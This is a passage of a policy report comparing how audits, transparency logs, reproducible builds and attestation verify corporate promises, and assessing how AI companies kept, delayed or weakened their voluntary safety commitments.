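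The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, which J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports as a 28% cut. Nearly all of the improvement was in water pollution, and most of it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could be chance. The regulator usually reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for extreme violations, so a plant slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest report.

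Duflo and colleagues could not separate the effects of the four changes, because every plant in the new system received all of them. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus mattered by itself, but its timing was not randomised. The experiment therefore does not prove that independent payment alone would be enough. The researchers argue that it probably would not be, because a plant that still chose its own auditor could look for a lenient one.

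It is also uncertain how well the result applies to privacy. An engineer can return to the same chimney two weeks later and measure the same pollutant, while a privacy assessor must judge a large company with many products and changing software. But the old Gujarat system closely resembled the assessments of Facebook and Google in the respects that the researchers changed. In both, the company chose and paid the checker, and nobody routinely repeated the checker's tests. The Gujarat regulator adopted random assignment across the state in 2015.

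### Certificate Transparency: making secret certificates visible

When a browser connects to a bank's website, it must verify that the site belongs to the bank. The site presents a certificate, a file in which a company called a certificate authority confirms that a particular encryption key belongs to that web address. Browsers accept certificates from dozens of authorities, and almost any of them can issue one for any address. A dishonest or careless authority can therefore help someone impersonate the bank and read its customers' messages.

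In 2011, hackers broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority that had passed outside audits, and issued themselves a certificate for Google's sites. Somebody used it to intercept traffic from around 300,000 internet addresses, nearly all in Iran. DigiNotar had discovered the break-in weeks before the public learned of it but did not disclose it.

Google engineers then designed Certificate Transparency, which makes it hard to use a certificate in secret. It works as follows:

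1. Before issuing a certificate, the authority sends a copy to several public logs.
2. Each log returns a signed receipt promising to add the certificate, usually within a day.
3. The authority attaches the receipts to the certificate.
4. The browser rejects a certificate that lacks them. Chrome has done this for all certificates issued since May 2018.
5. Website owners search the logs for certificates that they did not request.

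The operator of a log could try to cheat by deleting an embarrassing entry. To prevent this, each log uses a Merkle tree, which is built from hashes. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and changing the file in any way changes the code. Suppose a log contains four certificates, A, B, C and D. The operator hashes each one, then hashes the results in pairs, and finally hashes the two pairs together:

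root = H( H( H(A), H(B) ), H( H(C), H(D) ) )

The operator signs and publishes the root. To prove that C is in the log, it only has to supply H(D) and the combined hash of A and B. Anyone can then compute the root from C and check that it matches the published one. Even for a log of a billion certificates, the proof needs only about 30 hashes. A similar proof shows that today's log contains everything in yesterday's, in the same order. The operator could not produce this proof if it had removed or altered an entry.

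The system exposed violations by one of the largest certificate authorities, the security company Symantec. On 14 September 2015 a Symantec subsidiary issued a certificate for google.com without Google's knowledge. Google found it in the logs and announced this four days later. Symantec said its staff had created the certificate during testing, and at first it reported 23 such certificates. After Google found more, the count rose above 2,600. Google then required Symantec to log every new certificate, and in January 2017 an independent researcher used the logs to find further violations. Symantec sold its certificate business that year, and in October 2018 Chrome stopped accepting certificates issued under Symantec's old system.

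The logs do not prevent a bad certificate or show that a website is honest, and they expose bad certificates only if somebody checks them. Between February 2024 and August 2025, a Croatian authority issued 12 unauthorised certificates for 1.1.1.1, an address that the internet company Cloudflare uses for a privacy service. The certificates appeared in the public logs, but Cloudflare learned of them only in September 2025 and admitted that its monitoring had failed. A log operator could also show different versions of its log to different people, which outsiders can detect only by comparing what they received.

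### Reproducible builds: matching an app to its published code

Some developers publish their source code, the human-readable instructions for a program, so that outsiders can check their privacy promises. An expert could confirm, for example, that a messaging app never sends the user's contacts to the developer. But people install a finished program that the developer built from the source code, and that program might contain code the developer didn't publish.

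A reproducible build closes this gap. Normally, two people who build a program from the same source code get slightly different files, because the software records details such as the time and folder name. The developer removes these differences and publishes the exact tools and settings. Anyone can then build the program and compare its hash with that of the official version. If the hashes match, the official program came from the published code. The messaging service Signal has offered this check for its Android app since 2016.

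The check cannot show that the source code is harmless or that anybody has read it carefully. A compromised build tool could insert the same hidden code into everyone's copy. The check also does not cover the company's servers, where the longest-hidden breaches in the enforcement cases took place.

There is no well-known case of a rebuild catching a company breaking a privacy promise, but a rebuild could have exposed the attack on SolarWinds. In 2020 hackers inserted malicious code into SolarWinds' network software while the company was building it, and about 18,000 customers installed the result. The stored source code was clean, so an independent build would have produced a different file from the one customers installed. But the code was private, so only SolarWinds could have arranged the comparison.

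In 2024, somebody hid a back door in the release files of XZ Utils, a free compression tool that many Linux systems use. Anyone who rebuilt the program from those files would have reproduced the back door. A Microsoft engineer found it because logging in to a computer took half a second longer than usual.

### Remote attestation: checking a server before sending it data

Remote attestation extends this kind of check to a company's servers. A chip in the server records which software the machine has loaded and signs the result with a secret key built into the hardware. Despite the name, this has little in common with the attestations that accountants gave Facebook.

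Apple uses the method in Private Cloud Compute, which it announced in June 2024 for AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone. The company promised to use the data only to answer the request, to keep none of it afterwards, and to prevent even its own staff from seeing it. The phone checks a server in these steps:

1. Apple publishes the hash of every version of the server software in a public log that works much like the certificate logs. It also publishes the software itself for researchers to inspect.
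2. When a server starts, its security chip computes the hash of the software it is loading and signs it.
3. The phone verifies that the signature comes from a genuine Apple server and that the hash appears in the public log.
4. The phone encrypts the request so that only servers that passed the check can read it.

If Apple secretly installed different software that kept users' requests, the software's hash would change and phones would not send it data. Apple could add the new hash to the log, but that would leave a public record of the software. Because Apple would have to defeat its own hardware or publish evidence of the change to break this commitment, it is much stronger than a sentence in a privacy policy.

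Researchers still have to establish that the published software does what Apple says. Most of it is available only as compiled programs, which are harder to study than source code, though Apple has published the source of some important parts. Apple also offers rewards of up to $1 million for finding serious flaws. These checks have revealed no misconduct, but after little more than two years, that could mean either that Apple has kept its promise or that researchers have missed a violation.

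Users also have to trust the chip, which Apple designs and whose keys it certifies. In October 2025 academic researchers used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract the signing keys from widely used Intel and AMD server processors. With such a key, they could make a compromised server appear genuine. The attack, called TEE.fail, did not involve Apple's chips and required physical access to the machine. But the company that runs a data centre has that access, and it is the party that users want to check. Apple says an outside observer watches part of its hardware inspections, so users again rely partly on a checker that the company selects.

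### What the working schemes have in common

| Scheme | Who pays for the check | What the checker can see | What is public | What follows a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe | The website | Mainly the site's own answers | Members and complaint reports | Almost never loss of the seal |
| Safe Harbor | Nobody, unless the company buys a seal | The company's declaration | The list and most policies | Nothing until 2009 |
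| FTC assessments before 2019 | The company | Controls that the company chose | A redacted report | Questions from FTC staff, seldom a penalty |
| Gujarat, new system | A central fund | Emissions, measured directly | Reports go to the regulator | Lower pay for inaccurate auditors, penalties for the worst polluters |
| Certificate Transparency | Log operators and website owners | Every logged certificate | The same | Browsers can reject the authority |
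| Reproducible builds | Whoever rebuilds the program | Source code and finished program | The same, if the code is open | No fixed consequence |
| Private Cloud Compute | Apple and outside researchers | Published server software | The same, with a log of every version | Phones refuse to send data |

The evidence is strongest for the new Gujarat system and Certificate Transparency. In both, the checkers did not depend on the company for future work, and they examined what it did rather than what it said it did. Other people could also repeat the check. An auditor in Gujarat knew that an engineer might measure the same chimney, and Symantec could not dispute a certificate that anyone could download.

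Both schemes also gave the results to somebody who could act on them and had a reason to. Google wanted to protect its users from false certificates and controlled a browser that could reject them. The Gujarat regulator could close a plant. Publishing the results mattered less. In Gujarat, sending the reports to the regulator was enough to change how the plants behaved, while Safe Harbor's failures were visible on public websites for years before anyone imposed a penalty.

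It is easier to give a checker independence and access than to write a promise that the checker can measure. Certificate Transparency checks only whether an authority issued a particular certificate. Twitter's promise to use phone numbers only for account security was much harder to test, because a checker would have had to follow the numbers through the company's advertising systems. An auditor with a secure income and full access might still have missed the numbers' use in advertising. The auditors whom AI developers must now hire will face the same difficulty wherever a promise includes nothing they can measure.

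## Scorecards of how AI companies met their commitments

Researchers can record what an app sends and compare it with the developer's promise. Many AI safety commitments concern work inside a company that outsiders cannot record, such as guarding model weights against theft, so researchers have scored what companies publish about it. For the commitments made to the White House in 2023, they found public evidence of about half of what the average company had promised. These scores mostly measure what a company tells the public, and it may have done more or less than it says.

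### Thirty indicators for the White House commitments

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored the 15 companies that signed in 2023 and Apple, which joined in July 2024. They split the eight commitments into 30 indicators, using the wording of the commitments themselves. A company got one point for an indicator if its own public documents showed that it had done what the indicator describes, and zero otherwise. The scoring had three steps:

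1. The researchers collected each company's blog posts, policies and model documentation up to 31 December 2024, and used Perplexity, an AI search service, to look for more. They ignored leaks and press reports.
2. Two of the four researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator.
3. The two agreed on 363 of the scores (75.6%), and all four discussed the others until they reached agreement.

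As part of their promise to protect model weights, the companies had committed to a "robust insider threat detection program", which looks for employees who might steal the weights. Wang and colleagues gave Anthropic the point for this indicator because its Responsible Scaling Policy mentions an insider risk programme. They gave Adobe zero because they found nothing relevant. They also gave Amazon zero, noting that they had found no evidence specific to Nova, its main family of models.

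A cloud company of Amazon's size very probably watches for theft by insiders, and its programme may well cover Nova, so Amazon's score of zero is weak evidence that it broke its promise. The point Anthropic received is also weak evidence that it kept its promise, because the point depends on a statement in Anthropic's own policy. This is like a privacy researcher accepting a developer's statement that an app sends no data without checking the app's traffic.

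OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points (83.3%), followed by Anthropic (80.0%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%). Apple came last with 13.3%. Average scores varied widely between commitments.

| Commitment | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Mark AI-generated audio and images | 4 | 92% |
| Publish reports on models | 7 | 64% |
| Research societal risks | 4 | 55% |
| Share information on risks | 4 | 53% |
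| Red-team models | 3 | 35% |
| Help with society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Protect model weights | 3 | 17% or 23% |

The two figures for model weights differ because Wang and colleagues score Palantir inconsistently. In the abstract, they count Palantir among 11 companies with zero points and give an average of 17%. In their detailed tables, they give Palantir full marks, which raises the average to 22.9% and leaves 10 companies at zero. The same inconsistency seems to explain most of the difference between the overall average in the published abstract (52%) and in the results (53.3%).

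Low scores on weight security are hard to interpret for two other reasons. A company that describes its defences in detail may help a thief, and the promise made little sense for signatories that largely do not develop models. Wang and colleagues acknowledge both problems. On the first, they note that at least one company had met each of the three indicators, so the others could probably disclose more without harm.

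The 92% for marking AI-generated content overstates how well companies did, because those that do not make audio or images, such as Anthropic, got all four points by default. The eight companies that do make them averaged 83.9%.

### Early and late signatories

The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, and the eight that signed in September averaged 44.6%. Both groups had at least 15 months before the cut-off date, so extra time cannot explain much of the gap. Apple, which signed later, had only five months. Wang and colleagues suggest that the commitments fitted the early signatories' businesses better. That is plausible, because the July group included most of the leading US model developers, while the September group included companies such as Salesforce and Palantir, which mainly sell business software.

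Six of the seven July signatories also belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety. These six averaged 74.4%, compared with 40.7% for the other ten companies. Membership alone could earn a company two points, because members share information about risks through the forum. Those two points account for at most 7 percentage points of the 34-percentage-point gap between the groups.

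The rubric can also be too harsh or too generous. Adobe said it red-teams its image generator but got no point for internal red-teaming because the researchers could not tell which risks the testing covered. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, even though the researchers noted that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. They had decided to credit constructive steps even when a company's other conduct conflicted with them.

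A high score does not show that the commitments changed anything. OpenAI may already have been doing many of these things before July 2023, or planning to do them anyway. The study has no scores from before the signing, so it cannot separate the effect of the commitments from the company's ordinary practice.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, grades a smaller group of companies about twice a year. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, a panel of seven experts graded nine companies. The panel included the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Yi Zeng and the governance researcher Robert Trager.

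The institute's staff collected evidence on 37 indicators, up to 3 June 2026. They used public documents, test results and press reports, and sent the companies a 35-question survey. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai (a Chinese developer formerly called Zhipu) replied. The reviewers then graded the companies in six areas, such as risk assessment and governance. Each reviewer decided how much weight to give the indicators in an area, and not every reviewer graded every area. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades for each area and then averaged the six results.

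The table compares the results with those in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025). The numbers follow the US grading scale, from 0 for an F to 4.0 for an A. The institute appears to round down, which makes Anthropic's 2.66 a C+ rather than a B-, which starts at 2.7.

| Company | Overall, 2025 | Overall, 2026 | Safety framework, 2025 | Safety framework, 2026 |
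|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.64) | C+ (2.66) | C | B- |
| OpenAI | C (2.10) | C (2.28) | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C- (1.76) | C (2.01) | D+ | C |
| Meta | D (1.06) | D+ (1.32) | D+ | C- |
| Z.ai | F (0.62) | D- (0.88) | F | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not graded | D- (0.87) | Not graded | D- |
| xAI | D (1.23) | F (0.65) | D+ | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.37) | F (0.47) | F | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | F (0.33) | Not graded | F |

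These grades cover more than whether a company kept its promises. The reviewers also considered how models performed on safety benchmarks, whether the company works with the military, and whether it has a credible plan for controlling AI that surpasses humans. DeepSeek got an F although it had made few promises, having never signed the White House or Seoul commitments. A company could keep every promise and still get a poor grade because it had promised little.

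The institute's own views also affect what it measures. Its indicators include whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe, and whether the company answered the institute's survey. When the results came out, the institute's chair, Max Tegmark, said that AI companies were "sprinting toward a cliff", according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The reviewers gave the grades, but the institute's staff chose the reviewers and the indicators. The institute keeps each reviewer's grades confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how much the seven reviewers disagreed. Wang and colleagues, by contrast, published the reason for every score.

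The institute acknowledges that it cannot verify what the companies report and has to assume they are telling the truth. It also says it often cannot tell a company with poor safety practices from one that discloses little. It does not grade how well companies protect their model weights because they reveal too little about it.

### Pledges to pause

The panel's most important finding, according to the Future of Life Institute, is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or voided earlier pledges to pause if their models approached specified danger thresholds, in some cases by making the pledge depend on what competitors do. This finding depends much less on trusting the companies, because anyone can check it by comparing the old and new versions of their policies. Only five of the nine companies had published a safety framework, and the finding covers all five except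 xAI.

The institute's grades barely reflect this weakening. All four companies got a better grade for their safety framework in 2026 than in 2025, although one reviewer thought Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The companies had added detail to their frameworks, which the reviewers rewarded, and the panel's membership had changed slightly. A developer can therefore improve its grade while withdrawing the promise that would be hardest to keep.

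### What companies did about outsiders' findings

Casper, Singh and colleagues (2026), in the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, came closer to measuring conduct. They asked what AI companies did after an outside evaluator found a problem with one of their models. The Belfer Center is a research institute at Harvard. The researchers narrowed down the findings as follows:

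1. They collected 449 evaluation reports from government institutes, universities and evaluation organisations, published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models.
2. They kept 211 findings that were adverse, came from empirical tests, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and might pose a credible hazard by the standards of the developers' own safety frameworks.
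3. Of these, 179 met criteria for significant risk that they had set in advance.
4. For each of the 179, they looked for a specific and proportionate response on the public record.

They found no such response to 154 of the findings (86.0%). To count, a response had to be a specific measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. The company also had to document it publicly and connect it explicitly to the finding.

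Suppose a university team finds that a certain type of prompt gets a model to explain how to grow a dangerous virus. The developer builds a filter against such prompts within a week and mentions "improved safeguards" in its next release notes. Under this definition, the filter does not count as a response, because the developer did not name the team's report.

A company may have good reasons for staying silent. Describing a fix can help attackers get around it, and the company may have found the problem before the outsiders did. It may also have replaced the model by the time the report came out. Companies had only a few months to respond to findings from the summer of 2026 before the study appeared in November.

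Still, companies have some reason to announce when they fix a serious problem, because prompt action makes them look responsible. So their silence after most of the 179 findings is at least mild evidence that they often did little. The 86% is better read as a rough upper limit on how often they failed to act than as an estimate.

The public record of outside findings is also incomplete. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* examined 519 evaluations that developers cited in 75 system cards and classified 68% of them as internal. Some developers also let evaluators see confidential information under agreements that limit what they can publish. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) points out that an exit clause in such an agreement can let a developer withhold adverse findings, so that the public learns only that a review took place. Outsiders cannot tell whether companies have fixed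 more or fewer of these private findings than of the published ones.

Even if a company is shown not to have responded to an outside finding, it might not have broken a commitment, because none of the joint commitments requires companies to publish their responses to such findings. Developers also usually judge for themselves whether a model has reached a threshold in their safety framework. Casper and colleagues also looked for action by policymakers and found some for 40 of the 211 findings, but it was binding in only one case.

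### Why these are not divergence rates

These results are not directly comparable with those of the app studies because the researchers count failures differently. App researchers count an app as failing when they observe it sending data that the developer left out of its policy. The Spanish app study found this in 22.5% of apps. The AI researchers count a company as failing when they find no document showing that it did what it promised. Wang and colleagues found no public evidence for about 47% of the promised actions.

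The scores also use different units. Wang and colleagues reported the share of indicators that each company met, whereas an app fails if it leaves even one type of data undisclosed. No company got all 30 points, so under the standard used for apps, the failure rate would be 100%.

Two further numbers are necessary to turn a disclosure score into an estimate of how often companies failed to do what they promised:

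failure rate = (share undocumented × share of those not done) + (share documented × share of those untrue)

In the White House study, 53% of the promised actions are documented and 47% are not. If companies did 80% of the undocumented actions and 5% of their documented claims are untrue, they would have failed on about 12% of the promised actions. If they did only 20% of the undocumented actions and 20% of their documented claims are untrue, the failure rate would be 48%. Both sets of assumptions fit the published scores equally well.

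The better privacy studies measured something close to the last number in the formula. For instance, 28% to 39% of covered websites that promised to honour Global Privacy Control set no fewer advertising cookies when a visitor turned it on. None of the AI scorecards contains a comparable check of whether the companies' statements are true.

A company that discloses little may not have promised to disclose more. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. It found safety test results for 31 of them (3.6%), and only nine of those had results available by the launch date, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). The companies may have tested the other models privately. At least two of the companies, Alibaba and DeepSeek, had not signed the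 Seoul commitments. The companies averaged about 95 models each, so many of the models were probably small or minor versions that a safety framework would not cover. The 3.6% figure shows how little outsiders can learn about these models, but it does not measure how often the companies broke commitments.

### Promises to publish

When a company has promised to publish something, it keeps the promise by disclosing it. The White House commitment on public reports is a promise of this kind, and the average score on it was 64%. In the tables by Wang and colleagues, all 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also helps to sell them, but only five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) reported safety evaluations.

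The remaining 36% is not an exact breach rate. The commitment covered only new models above a certain level of capability, and the researchers scored each company's main model, which may have fallen below that level. The companies had also promised to publish safety evaluations only where they could do so responsibly.

The Seoul commitments are a simpler test, because the signatories promised to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit in February 2025. Shortly after the deadline, The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, reported that most of the 16 original signatories had not fully met the promise. Ten months later, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted 12 companies with published frameworks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* reports that 20 companies had signed by then, so about 40% of the signatories had no framework in METR's count.

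The Future of Life Institute's more recent 2026 index covers nine companies, seven of which had signed the Seoul commitments. By June 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published a framework, while Mistral and Z.ai had not. The institute also lists Anthropic's framework as substantially implemented, but its source is Anthropic's own survey answer.

The 40% can reasonably be compared with the Safe Harbor privacy scheme, where about 17% of current members had no accessible privacy policy that mentioned the scheme when Connolly checked in 2008. AI developers did worse, but they had promised something harder. A company can add a paragraph on Safe Harbor to its privacy policy in an afternoon, but to write a safety framework it must choose thresholds, tests and safeguards. Some signatories, such as Inflection, have also stopped competing to build the most capable models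 and may see no need for a framework. That explanation does not apply to Mistral and Z.ai, which were still developing large models sixteen months after the deadline.

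## What AI companies did when a safety commitment became costly

The scorecards mostly rate what companies publish in ordinary times. Promises are harder to keep when doing so would delay a product, use scarce computing power or let a competitor get ahead. The table lists nine such cases since 2023. Companies weakened the promise in three, delivered promised work late or apparently not at all in three, and largely kept the promise in three. Where they kept it, the known consequences were extra computing, weeks of delay and, in one case, a cancelled release. Where they weakened it, the original wording could have forced them to stop for an unknown length of time while competitors carried on. Like the privacy enforcement cases, the nine are not a random sample, so they can't show how often companies keep their promises.

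| Company and promise | Date | Pressure | What the company did | Who revealed it | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: a fifth of its 2023 computing power for alignment research | July 2023 to May 2024 | Other teams needed the same chips | Not performed, according to press accounts | Former staff and journalists | OpenAI dissolved the team |
| Google DeepMind: hold back models that lack safeguards | Feb 2025 | Competitors without similar rules | Weakened | The company | Outside reviewers objected |
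| Google: a report on each significant model | Mar 2025 | Release schedule | About three weeks late | Journalists | Complaint from British politicians |
| OpenAI: a report on each significant model | Apr 2025 | Release schedule | No system card for GPT-4.1 | Journalists | OpenAI said the model did not need one |
| OpenAI: fixed safeguards for dangerous models | Apr 2025 | Competitors without safeguards | Weakened | The company | OpenAI did not invoke the new clause for Astra |
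| Anthropic: stricter safeguards at a danger threshold | May 2025 | Launch of a new model | Kept, after narrowing one part | The company | Safeguards remained in place |
| Anthropic: pause if safeguards are not ready | Feb 2026 | Competition, little regulation | Weakened | The company | Four more revisions by July |
| OpenAI: pause at the "Critical" threshold | Aug 2026 | A faster-growing competitor | Largely kept | The company | Training resumed and the model came out in September |
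| OpenAI: hold back models that fall short on safety | Sept 2026 | Launch planned for October | Kept | Journalists, then the company | OpenAI cancelled the launch |

### Promises that companies rewrote

Anthropic made the largest change. In its original Responsible Scaling Policy, it promised to match each level of dangerous capability with a set of safeguards, which it called an AI Safety Level (ASL). According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research centre GovAI, the company also promised to pause development and deployment if it could not get the safeguards ready before a model reached the next level.

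The new version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026. In its changelog, Anthropic describes its earlier commitment as one "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". The company now separates what it plans to do regardless of other companies from what it recommends to the whole industry. It says of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

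Anthropic still promises to delay a model in two situations. Both involve a "highly capable" model, which Anthropic defines as one that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year.

- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay its own until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead.
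- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

Suppose Anthropic has such a model and can't show that it is safe, while a competitor with weak protections is a few months behind. Neither promise applies, the first because the competitor is close and the second because its protections are weak. Anthropic may then go ahead, whereas the old policy would normally have required it to stop.

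Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons. First, its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold. For example, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, but a long laboratory trial gave ambiguous results. Second, governments had done less than it had hoped. Third, a single company might be unable to put some future safeguards in place, since the research institute RAND considers its own highest standard of security for model weights "currently not possible". Anthropic also argued that if it paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Firstpost reports that Anthropic cited "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider.

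Critics objected that this was a different promise. A commenter discussing *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong wrote that Anthropic employees had never described the policy as depending on what other companies did, and called the move from an unconditional to a conditional policy a massive change. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the AI blogger Zvi, reported that many close observers believe Anthropic broke its commitments.

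"Weakening" is the better description, because Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the text and did so before it reached the levels concerned. "Unconditional" is also a little too strong, because from October 2024 a footnote had allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a threshold without equivalent ones. But that exception became the general rule, and the critics are right that this matters to anyone who relied on the promise. Anthropic says it had hoped that governments would be coordinating safeguards by the time the hardest levels arrived. If so, keeping the promise depended from the start on government action that Anthropic did not control.

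Anthropic took on new duties at the same time. It now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, in which it must explain why it thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks. Outside experts must review the report if it covers highly capable models and Anthropic has removed important information from the public version. These promises are easier to check than the old one because outsiders can see whether a report has appeared, but Anthropic also gives up much less by keeping them.

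Anthropic had issued four more versions by July 2026, according to the changelog in a later edition of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). In the first of them, the company clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit, which is a permission and not a commitment it could break.

A year earlier, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had made their promises depend on what competitors did. Under OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, it could release only models whose risk it rated "medium" or lower after safeguards, whatever other companies did. In April 2025 it added a clause that lets it relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI reasoned that such a release would raise the risk to everyone and limit how much its own safeguards could reduce that risk. To use the clause, OpenAI must announce the change,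 judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

*AI Safety Frameworks* (2026), a critical blog post by The AI Downside, objects that companies write these rules, can revise them at will and grade their own compliance. The conditions answer only part of this objection, because the public would learn that OpenAI had used the clause, but OpenAI would still decide whether the competitor's safeguards were worse.

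Google DeepMind wrote in May 2024 that if a model reached a warning threshold before safeguards were ready, it would pause further deployment or development, or take other steps such as running more precise tests. In February 2025 it added that its adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones, arguing that one company's precautions do much less good if others do not take them. Axios reported that reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's index described the industry's retreat from pause commitments as "moving the goalposts".

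Each company's argument is reasonable by itself, but in combination the clauses mean that one careless developer could free all three companies from their most demanding promises. Suppose a developer releases a model that can help people make biological weapons and does nothing to prevent misuse. OpenAI could then relax its safeguards to a level just above that developer's. Google DeepMind could decide that too few companies were following similar rules, and Anthropic would have no duty to match its more careful competitors.

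### Missing computing power and late reports

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people, and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, over four years. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, after both its leaders resigned. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that the team had at times struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests and had never provided the promised share.

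The pledge was smaller than it sounded, because the 20% referred to the computing power OpenAI had in mid-2023. If that computing power doubled every year, the same amount would be 2.5% of the total in the fourth year. OpenAI dissolved the team that was supposed to use the computing power and published no account of how much the team received, though it could argue that it still has time because the four years run until July 2027. People outside OpenAI learned of the problem after about ten months, and only because former staff talked.

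People noticed missing reports much sooner. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available for three weeks without a report, and journalists asked about the report during that time. In August 2025, 60 British politicians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments.

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025 without a system card. A spokesperson said the model was "not a frontier model" and would not get a system card, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025).

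Both companies defended themselves by citing the type of model they had released. OpenAI had the better defence, because the White House commitments of July 2023 covered only models more powerful than the industry's best at the time, and GPT-4.1 probably was not. Google called Gemini 2.5 Pro experimental, but it had also advertised the model as its most intelligent and let the public use it. Calling a model experimental does not change the risks to its users.

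### Promises that companies kept at a cost

In May 2025 Anthropic applied its ASL-3 safeguards for the first time, to its new model Claude Opus 4. It had promised to do this once a model could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic was not sure that Opus 4 had this ability, but could not rule it out. The safeguards included stronger protection of the model's weights, and programs called classifiers that scan users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous material.

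This is fairly good evidence that the promise influenced what Anthropic did. The test results were ambiguous, and the company could have read them in the way that saved money. It later wrote that it developed increasingly accurate classifiers to comply with its own policy. It also said that the safeguards came at "reasonable costs", so this case does not show what Anthropic would do if the costs were severe.

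Anthropic had also made the security part easier to meet. On 14 May, eight days before it released Opus 4, it changed a footnote about which thieves its security had to stop (Anthropic, 2026). The standard had previously made an exception only for highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state. The new version extended the exception to all sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled engineer who decides alone to steal the weights. Anthropic called the revision minor, and the company may have met the older standard too.

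Anthropic had done something similar on a smaller scale in October 2024. It reported that it had finished one round of safety tests three days later than its policy allowed, and that some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. In the same update, it extended the interval between tests from three months to six, saying this would avoid rushed work. Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing breaches that no outsider could have found. The longer interval also made Anthropic much less likely to miss a testing deadline again.

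OpenAI made a more visible sacrifice in August 2026. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company had committed, under its Preparedness Framework, to pause development when a model reached the "Critical" threshold so that it could work out further safeguards. A model can meet this threshold in cybersecurity by finding unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and developing working attacks without human help. On 7 August, OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that an unreleased model called Astra had reached the threshold, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

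OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) confirms that the company paused reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks. In this stage of training, a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, until 28 August. On 1 September, it concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was Critical and that its new safeguards were good enough for release. It launched the model that month.

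OpenAI said the new security measures had come at "great cost" and had delayed its research. It estimated that the new monitoring added about 20% to the computing used by the work being monitored. The measures also came when investors were disappointed with OpenAI's growth, according to Liu (2026) in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, a report by the Chinese business outlet Yicai. OpenAI's revenue had risen 18% in a quarter to $6.7 billion, while Anthropic's exceeded $11.5 billion. Anthropic had also just said that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

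Whether OpenAI fully kept its promise depends on what "pause" means. The company continued smaller training runs and, under stricter controls, some work on Astra. The two-week pause followed a serious security incident in July, so OpenAI might have stopped even without the framework. On the day it announced the pause, OpenAI also said it was rewriting the framework.

Keeping its staff is a more plausible motive for OpenAI's pause than marketing. Andrew Freedman, who co-founded the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without a pause. Some online commenters quoted by Liu suspected that the pause was marketing or a cover for a disappointing training run, and pointed out that outsiders could not tell the difference. Marketing is unlikely because OpenAI was drawing attention to the danger of its own models while investors wanted faster growth.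 Former OpenAI board member Helen Toner called the pause a positive sign.

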